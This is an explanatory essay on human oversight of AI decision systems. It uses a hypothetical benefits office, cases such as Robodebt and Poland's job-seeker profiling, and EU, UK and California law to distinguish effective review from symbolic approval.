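# Human Oversight of AI: Telling Real Control from Symbolic Approval

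## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what makes an approval step symbolic?

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. A radiologist does this work when she corrects a computer-generated report on a brain scan. So does an engineer who notices, over several weeks, that the same software has begun to miss bleeds and takes it out of use. Hospitals, banks, employers, welfare agencies and armed forces rely on AI systems whose mistakes can hurt people, and lawmakers have often responded by demanding a human in charge. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk.

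Oversight often takes the form of an approval layer, a step at which a person, a committee or a program must approve an AI output before it takes effect. Some approval layers stop bad outputs, while others are symbolic, meaning they leave a record of consent but hardly ever change an outcome, even when the AI is wrong. The two are hard to tell apart on paper because both produce a name, a date and a yes, so the test is what happens to wrong outputs. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that a layer is symbolic, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also approve nearly everything.

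### Oversight as assigned work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed definition of oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. On their account, an organisation deliberately names overseers, trains them and gives them a place in its structure, so a clerk who happens to spot an error is not an overseer. Overseers monitor the system by comparing what it does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. They also intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating a case or having the model retrained. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

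Human oversight can have more or less demanding aims. The least demanding is handover, where people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because people must find bad outputs among good ones and decide whether to override them. The most demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people trust the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either alone. Most approval layers are meant to detect errors.

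### A benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model that reads claims and recommends whether to grant or refuse each one. It makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 50 are wrong, meaning that a careful caseworker with the full file and enough time would decide otherwise. Some of the 50 are to refuse people who qualify, and others are to pay people who do not. Nobody in the office knows which recommendations are wrong.

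Five caseworkers split the recommendations, 200 each, and approve or reject them one by one. A supervisor must countersign the approved recommendations before the payment or refusal letter goes out. A compliance unit audits decisions after they take effect.

Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task and its risks, the AI system, any people who use it, and the organisation's rules and routines. The oversight layer is used to monitor and act on the task layer, and has its own task, staff, organisation and sometimes software. They divide oversight into three types according to what the overseer monitors and can change. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces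 legal and contractual duties.

| Layer | Hospital example from Gaube and colleagues | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An AI tool marks suspected bleeding in head scans; clinicians read the marks and decide on treatment | The model recommends; caseworkers decide claims under benefit rules and deadlines |
| Real-time oversight | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report | A caseworker rejects a recommendation, or the supervisor declines to countersign |
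| Systemic oversight | A system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy and retrains the model | Nobody has this job |
| Compliance oversight | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | The compliance unit audits past decisions |

The completed table shows that no one in the benefits office has the task of noticing patterns across cases. If the model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, each caseworker sees only a few odd cases. Gaube and colleagues expect the layers to pass information to one another, so that a front-line overseer who cannot repair the model reports the problem to somebody who can. The benefits office has no one assigned to receive such reports, though the compliance unit might happen to pick one up.

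The caseworkers also appear twice in the framework, since its boxes stand for roles and one person can hold several. They use the recommendations to do their job, and they are supposed to guard against errors in those recommendations.

### Necessary to a decision, or able to correct it

Discussions of these roles mostly use two phrases. When a human is "in the loop", no output takes effect until a person acts on it. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. People use the phrases loosely, partly because "human in the loop" comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model.

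Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override one, or stop the process itself. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

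A small software change would turn the benefits office's gates into switches. The office now pays a claim once a caseworker and the supervisor have clicked "approve". It could instead pay every claim after two days unless one of them objects. The staff and screens would stay the same, but if everyone were absent, claims would pile up under the old rule and be paid under the new one. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the human's role in kind, although an influential scale of automation levels places the two arrangements on neighbouring rungs, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

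Corrective control depends on timing. Someone who can act before an output takes effect can still correct that decision, even if the review happens in a batch hours later. The compliance unit sees only finished decisions, so its findings can at best improve next month's decisions. People can also exercise control in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them with experience. For instance, the office might rule that the model may never recommend refusing a claim with missing documents. Baum and Laux expect this kind of control to remain workable for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, in settings where the agents act too fast for anyone to follow.

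An approval step can be required for every decision without correcting any of them. For example, a caseworker might click "approve" 200 times a day without opening a file. No decision goes out without her click, but a wrong one goes out just as a right one would. Approval is symbolic when the decision would not have gone out if the person had done nothing, but would have gone out even if the AI's output had been wrong. Baum and Laux conclude that such a caseworker is not an overseer. For them, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially.

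By the same reasoning, a vigilant reviewer who rarely objects still exercises real oversight. When she approves a correct recommendation, her attention makes no visible difference to that case, but she would have objected to a defective one. Baum and Laux count this watchful restraint as a large part of good oversight.

Baum and Laux go a step further and hold that oversight is by definition a corrective role, which clashes with common usage. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, describe the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight. Much of this disagreement is about words, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gate and overseer. Their substantive point is a warning that someone who must act for the process to run is part of that process and may lose the distance needed to judge it. This is a reason to place an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance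 level. A mandatory sign-off shows that an organisation has a gate, but showing that it has an overseer requires separate evidence.

### When approval is a formality

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and contrasts this with a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". It calls oversight effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

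One of its cases closely resembles the benefits office. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each received. Client advisers had formal authority to override the sorting but could barely use it in practice. They had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

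*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements *fictional human oversight*, because the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. That capacity depends on things such as time, information and real authority. However, a definition based only on capacity doesn't fit some failures well. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. Defining symbolic approval by what happens to wrong outputs covers both the Polish advisers, who could hardly object, and the Australian staff, whose managers gave them reasons not to.

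The design of the approval step also limits what a reviewer can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of approval in Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents, a platform for building AI agents. In one, the user only confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent returns control to a person, who can change the details or add context before it continues. The second form gives a reviewer more ways to correct a mistake, although approving can become a habit in either. Anthropic and Perplexity, two AI companies, have both named approval fatigue as a weakness, in which people pay less attention after many similar requests and approve without looking.

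### Governability

Systems that people control by means other than approving each output need a broader concept. Governability is the degree to which people can detect what a system is doing wrong and correct, limit or stop it in time. Military policy uses the same or related terms. In 2020 the US military adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of them headed "Governable". The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* commits the department to engineering AI that does the job it was designed for. It also calls for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and for a way to disengage or shut down a system in use if it behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't specify whether the machine or its operators should do the detecting. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted a principle of "Governability" with much the same content, but added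 that AI applications must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and treated deactivation as one possible step among others.

Both texts pair the ability to detect problems with the power to stop the system. The head of the benefits office can switch the model off any morning, but that power is of little use while nobody can tell which 50 recommendations are wrong, or whether there will be 80 tomorrow.

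The American principle's status is now uncertain. The department, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy in January that does not mention the 2020 principles and orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new directives. Congress may write parts of the principle into law. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow human supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These systems would need a means of intervening in or ending an operation, a fail-safe for manual control and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge.

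The military principles focus on features that engineers build into a system. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, treat governability as a property of the system as an organisation uses it, including the workflow, the staff's reliance on the system and how warnings reach somebody with authority. This wider view suits the benefits office better, because the same model would be more governable in an office where somebody received the caseworkers' flags.

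Simons and Broniatowski also separate governance activity, such as reviews, dashboards, committees and audit evidence, from governance value, which appears only when that activity improves an organisation's ability to see, decide or correct. They had a language model play four roles in a lending company, from system owner to senior executive, and apply a well-known US framework for managing AI risk to difficult cases. Across 120 responses, the simulated staff could generally turn the framework into tasks for their own role. The process broke down later, when a concern had to reach someone with authority and lead to a correction. A language model also scored the answers, so the result suggests where such frameworks tend to fail but does not measure what happens in real companies.

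### Why organisations add steps that do little

Legal cover is one reason for symbolic approval steps. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that this wording makes the test whether a human was present in the chain, which a perfunctory approval step can satisfy. This cover may be weaker than it looks. They note that the EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The EDPS also lists, as a flawed assumption, the belief that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it.

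Approval steps also take little work to set up. Cutting the benefits model's errors from 50 a day to 20 would take data, engineers and probably months, while adding a countersignature takes a new button and part of a supervisor's day. The EDPS warns that organisations may then neglect testing because they believe people will catch any errors. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The system's providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

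Naming a person in the process also reassures people. Managers and claimants may assume that somebody would have noticed a mistake, and Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. When a mistake comes to light, responsibility can shift from the designers and the organisation to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat for a failure she had no real means to prevent. In the benefits office, a claimant who appeals against a wrongful refusal will find approvals from a caseworker and a supervisor on the file, but nothing to show whether either of them read the claim.

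## What must be true of reviewers for their control to be real?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A caseworker who opens every file can still fail to stop a wrong refusal if she lacks any one of these. She lacks causal power if the payment system discards her correction, epistemic access if the file is missing the payslip that would reveal the mistake, self-control if she is too tired to take in what she reads, and fitting intentions if she sees the mistake but lets it through because her manager counts closed cases.

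### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Unattractive options still count, so a working stop button gives a person causal power even though nobody wants to halt a production line for no reason.

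Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer needs to understand enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did, but there is much else she doesn't need to know.

Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. A person may lack it if they are severely sleep-deprived, or if their job is so uneventful that nobody could stay focused on it, such as watching a fleet of self-driving cars that almost never go wrong. A person can act quickly and still have self-control, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex.

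An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees university admissions could have every power and all the relevant facts, and use them to lower the rankings of well-ranked applicants of colour. Milder conflicts are more common. The benefits office's caseworkers, for example, both use the recommendations and guard against errors in them, and Sterz and colleagues warn that such double roles can pull a person's intentions away from oversight. Designers cannot rule out bad faith, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

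For Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, but caution that legal responsibility follows different rules. If they are right, an office that denies its caseworkers power or knowledge also loses its grounds for blaming them. Overseers seem to feel something similar. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, compared with overseers who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

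### Three public failures

England's 2020 school grades show what happens when an informed judgement has no causal power. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers, who knew the pupils best, estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For large classes, an algorithm from the exam regulator, Ofqual, then set the grades using the ranking, the school's past results and pupils' earlier attainment, but not the teachers' estimates. A teacher could enter a top grade for a pupil at a school that had rarely produced one, but in a large class the entry changed nothing. Nobody had appointed the teachers as overseers, but their choice of grade was a pseudo-option. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades came out below the teachers' estimates, and the government abandoned the calculated grades within days of their publication.

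The Polish advisers could override the algorithm, and their choice mattered because roughly a third of job seekers were placed in a category that offered almost no support and allowed no appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry figure that advisers changed the category in 0.58 per cent of cases. Other counts are higher but still below 4 per cent. Almost half the advisers had overridden the algorithm at least once, so they knew they could.

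Lack of time was one reason. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. An adviser can't learn much about someone's prospects in that time, so her epistemic access was poor even if she understood the software well.

Changing a category also took more effort than accepting it. The adviser had to type a justification only when making a change, and the program displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Sterz and colleagues say that having to explain decisions often makes people more careful, but that people who must file a report only when they override an output may accept outputs they would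 otherwise have changed.

The people who worked with the algorithm mostly did not think it was good, which is evidence against quality as the explanation for the low override rate. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. In the later study *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. The researchers trace this reluctance to policy and to how the work was organised, which suggests that telling advisers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

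Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on both knowledge and intentions. Its central error, treating annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year, was easy to explain. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The computer would then wrongly show that she had under-reported her income and owed money.

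A reviewer with her payslips could have seen this at once, but some reviewers had little information. Luke Baker reviewed decisions for Centrelink, the welfare agency, between 2014 and 2017. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that he testified there was "no rationale" for how the debts came up. The debt team had previously supplied an explanation with each debt, but under Robodebt it was missing. He also said that staff received no training in reviewing decisions based on averaging.

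Other staff understood the problem. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which frontline workers told the royal commission that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. Their obstacle was what the department rewarded. A former compliance officer, testifying under a pseudonym, described a "total obsession" with performance indicators and said that managers in effect told staff who raised concerns to shut up. *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports testimony from Karen Harfield, a general manager in the department, that senior staff resisted an overhaul because government budget targets required more interventions.

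The evidence for budget pressure is firmer than the evidence for quotas on individual workers. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* reports that a department spokesman denied that staff on income reviews had to meet weekly targets. Either a budget target or an individual quota could discourage a reviewer from checking a doubtful debt, because she finalises nothing while she checks it.

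### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe an individual reviewer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider the whole arrangement, including the people who designed the system and chose to use it. They wrote with autonomous weapons in mind, which may act without anyone approving their individual actions. They adapt a theory of free will on which people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons in the right way, and they propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

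The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the benefits office wants to pay everybody who qualifies, its model should recommend payment for claimants who qualify and refusal for the rest. A model that recommends refusing people with two jobs because it misreads their payslips fails this condition, no matter who signs the refusal letter.

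The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. This person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her accountable for its effects. She could be someone other than the reviewer, such as the manager who bought the model in the benefits office, provided that she had learned where it tends to fail before putting it into use.

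Poland's algorithm shows that tracking can't settle which reasons are relevant. The law asked for help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the scoring formula so that 60 per cent of job seekers would fall into the middle category and 20 per cent into each of the others. It later changed the split to 70 and 15. The formula quite closely followed the ministry's reasons for dividing up a small budget, and followed the reasons named in the law much less closely. Tracking does direct attention to the formula, which an adviser with five minutes and an override button could not change.

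Tracking has an advantage for fast systems because it can hold when no one approves individual outputs. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving. Tracing offers less protection when a decision is made. A manager who understood the model and accepted responsibility for it could answer for a wrongful refusal but may have had no chance to prevent it.

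### Apparent and actual involvement

A claimant who receives a signed letter will probably assume that the signer made the decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask whether it matters that humans appear to be in the loop, apart from whether they actually are. Appearance and reality can combine in four ways, shown here with examples from the benefits office.

| | A person really shapes the decision | No person really shapes it |
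|---|---|---|
| It looks like human judgement | A caseworker checks the claim and would reject a bad recommendation | A caseworker clicks "approve" without opening the file |
| It looks automatic | A clerk steers the model's result by choosing what to type in | The model pays simple claims by itself, and the office says so |

Symbolic approval belongs in the top right cell. The bottom left cell is easier to overlook. In Poland, for example, policymakers had promoted the profiling tool as objective, in contrast to the subjective judgement of local staff, but the advisers conducted the interviews and chose which standard answers to enter. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the list of 22 obstacles to work did not include homelessness. One adviser entered "too much competition" for people employers rejected because they had no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless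 person ended up in the lowest category, whatever the score.

So the Polish advisers had more influence than the override rate suggests, but they used it before the algorithm produced its result. The job seeker couldn't see which answers the adviser ticked, and the record would show an unchanged automatic result. Both mismatches mislead people who want to challenge a decision. People in the top right cell appeal to the judgement of someone who never exercised any, while those in the bottom left blame a formula for a person's choice.

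### A counterfactual test

Whether a reviewer has actual or only apparent control over a decision depends on how likely they would have been to change the outcome if the AI had been wrong.

The counterfactual test measures how likely a reviewer is to change an output, given her actual workload, files and incentives. Checking whether she was present or had the authority to object gives a different answer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines a human intervener as someone with the competence and authority "to potentially change" an output. That is a sensible minimum, but the Polish advisers had the authority and hardly ever used it.

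Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office notice 25 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations. They reject 20 and let the other five pass because rejecting takes too long. The supervisor then reverses five of the rejections to meet a deadline. The office stops 15 of the 50 errors, so its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, is 30 per cent. The answer to the counterfactual question for a typical wrong recommendation is therefore about three in ten.

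Each of the four conditions affects one of these steps. Epistemic access and self-control determine how many errors the caseworkers notice, intentions determine how many of those they reject, and causal power determines how many rejections stand. Weakness at one step limits how much improving the others can help. If the supervisor reversed every rejection, better training for the caseworkers would stop no errors, but the office could still show an auditor a list of rejections.

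The test also shows that an override rate has to be compared with the error rate. If every override corrects a mistake, the catch rate equals the override rate divided by the error rate, and if some overrides are themselves mistakes, it is lower. If the Polish algorithm put 5 per cent of job seekers in the wrong category, the advisers, who changed 0.58 per cent of categories, could have corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they could have caught all of them. The critics' complaints make the second possibility hard to believe, but the override rate alone can't rule it out.

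The answer also depends on the kind of error. A caseworker may nearly always notice a claim filed under the wrong name but almost never notice a misread payslip. Averaging her detection rates for the two would make her look moderately reliable and hide the fact that the office has almost no control over misread payslips.

### Objections to the criteria

Sterz and colleagues present their conditions as jointly sufficient, but a critic could object that this is true by definition. They write that an overseer has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her relevant objectives, so if she misses an error, one can always conclude that she did not know enough. They admit that the definition is vague and say the vagueness is intentional because needs differ between settings. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

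The conditions are more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none. An office can check whether rejections stand, whether files contain payslips and whether caseworkers have time to read them. Even when all of this is in place, a careful caseworker will sometimes misread a payslip, and the office needs the counterfactual test to find out how often.

Fitting intentions may not even be necessary. A caseworker who cares only about her bonus would stop many errors if the office paid her for each one she caught, and her control would pass the counterfactual test for as long as the bonus lasted. The best defence of the condition is that such control is fragile. She would stop looking for errors if the office began to pay for speed instead, and she would have no reason to look for errors that the bonus scheme left out.

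It is also unclear how far a reviewer needs to understand the model. She can catch many errors without understanding it if she can check the output against the facts. For example, a reviewer didn't need to read Robodebt's code to see that a woman without a job had not earned A$1,000 that fortnight. But a reviewer who doesn't know where a model tends to fail has no reason to doubt one output more than another, so she must check each case from the beginning. That takes about as long as deciding the case without the model, and offices usually buy such models to save that time. A reviewer with 200 cases a day therefore needs at least a rough guide to the model's weak points. She can get it from a colleague who understands the model, which is one reason to have the person the tracing condition requires.

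In many organisations, no one person meets all the conditions. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility when each of them has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. They don't extend their definition to groups, though they say others could adapt it. Robodebt shows why a group shouldn't count as meeting the conditions just because different members meet different ones. Some frontline staff knew what was wrong and senior managers had the power to change it, but the department went on issuing debts for years.

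A fairer standard is whether the office as a whole would have changed the outcome in time if the AI had been wrong. An office can meet this standard even when no member could have done so alone, as when a caseworker spots a pattern of errors, an engineer confirms it and a manager switches the model off that afternoon. For this to happen, people who notice a problem need a working way to reach the people who can act on it.

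Outside overseers also depend on such a route. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal among the institutional checks that did nothing to hinder the scheme. It also records the commissioner's dismay at the dishonesty and collusion that hid the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better channels for feedback from frontline staff, an obligation on managers to have a process for responding to it, and a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

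A group that passes the test may still leave a claimant with nobody to answer her complaint. The tracing condition therefore requires somebody who can answer for the outcome. In the benefits office, this could be the manager who receives the caseworkers' reports, if the office creates that post and gives the manager the power to suspend the model.

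## What do laws and military rules require of the human in charge?

If the office wrongly refuses a claimant's benefit, she needs a rule that a court or regulator will enforce. European data protection law already gives her one, and the AI Act will add more from the end of 2027. Most such rules require that a competent person be able to change the outcome, but hardly any require the organisation to show how often its reviewers stop wrong decisions.

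### Data protection law and the token human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan, a job or a benefit would usually have such effects. The article permits these decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

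An organisation can avoid Article 22 by putting a human in the process, but not by "fabricating human involvement", according to guidelines the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018. If an employee routinely applies the computer's profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who approves recommendations without opening the files does not meet these requirements.

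The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a loan decision that involved two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 would hardly ever apply, because the decision would be made by a human at the bank.

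The EU's highest court rejected this division of labour. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the judges noted that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their other reason, that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of circumventing Article 22 and a gap in legal protection. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if no individual invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

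The SCHUFA test concerns how much weight the score carries, not whether anyone would have stopped a wrong one. Suppose staff at one bank study every file and nearly always agree with a very accurate score, while staff at another never open a file. Their refusal figures could be identical, and both banks might be said to draw strongly on the score. Treating the banks alike is reasonable from the applicant's point of view, since she needs an explanation of the score in either case. But the ruling gives the first bank no obvious credit for studying the files.

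The court's reasoning also depended on the case involving three parties: an agency, a bank and a consumer. In the benefits office, the model and the caseworkers belong to the same authority, so a claimant would more likely argue that the caseworkers' involvement is a token gesture. The EDPS recommends going further as good practice, although it stresses that it is not interpreting the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says, the organisation should presume that the system is acting autonomously and oversee it effectively. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

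In a Dutch case, Uber had to prove that people had played a meaningful part in its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts. Its software had flagged signs of fraud, and Uber said that a specialist team investigated such flags and that two of its members had to agree before a driver lost access. A district court accepted in 2021 that these were human decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found the human role little more than symbolic despite the two approvals, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

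### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the regulators' idea into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

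The Act also makes it easier for organisations to admit that a decision is automated. They may now take most solely automated decisions if they tell the person, let her make representations and give her a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to hire a token human reviewer. However, human review may come only after an applicant has been refused, and only if she complains.

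Guidance on AI from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, predates the Act but describes in more detail what reviewers should do. They should actively check the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and they need real influence, including the authority and competence to go against it. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. Considering the input data matters in cases like the misread payslips, because a reviewer who sees only the model's summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

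California's privacy regulator has turned similar ideas into a short list. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about, for example, lending, housing, employment or healthcare, and businesses already using such technology must comply by January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business decides without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, she must:

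- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a business meets all three conditions, the rules don't apply to that decision. Otherwise it must notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision.

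California's list covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose: causal power and epistemic access. It covers self-control only indirectly and doesn't mention fitting intentions. A caseworker with 200 claims in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she could hardly "review and analyse" a thick file even if she wanted to. An investigator could infer from the workload alone that she doesn't meet California's second requirement. Poor incentives are harder to detect under these requirements, since Robodebt reviewers whose managers rewarded volume might have met all three on paper.

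### The EU's AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in a decision. The AI Act focuses more on whether people can control a system during use. Baum and Laux argue that the two laws describe structurally different roles for the human. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a decision to pass through a person before it takes effect, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone prepared and able to correct the system.

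The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee their use effectively. Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to carry out.

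Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column applies the list to the benefits office.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What the benefits office would need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that the model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, and a way to see such errors accumulate |
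| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Training and screens that remind caseworkers of this tendency |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of whether "refuse" means that the claimant is ineligible or that a document is missing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reject button, and rejections that stand |
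| (e) | Intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A way to suspend the model while staff go on paying claims by hand |

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because a person can be aware of a bias without resisting it, and the clause sets no level of performance that an aware overseer must reach. The other clauses also concern abilities, and the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five. A provider could supply a clear manual, a sensible screen and a stop button, and the office using the system could still give its caseworkers no time to use them.

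The opposite complaint is that the list is too demanding. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities", since the same person may have to monitor a system, detect problems, interpret outputs, intervene and decide when to stop. Oversight could then exist in name only, especially where staff don't fully understand or control the system. The two complaints are compatible, because a long list of abilities without any measure of results lets an organisation appoint someone who only looks capable on paper.

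Paragraph 5 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so both checks can come from the team that wants the match. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

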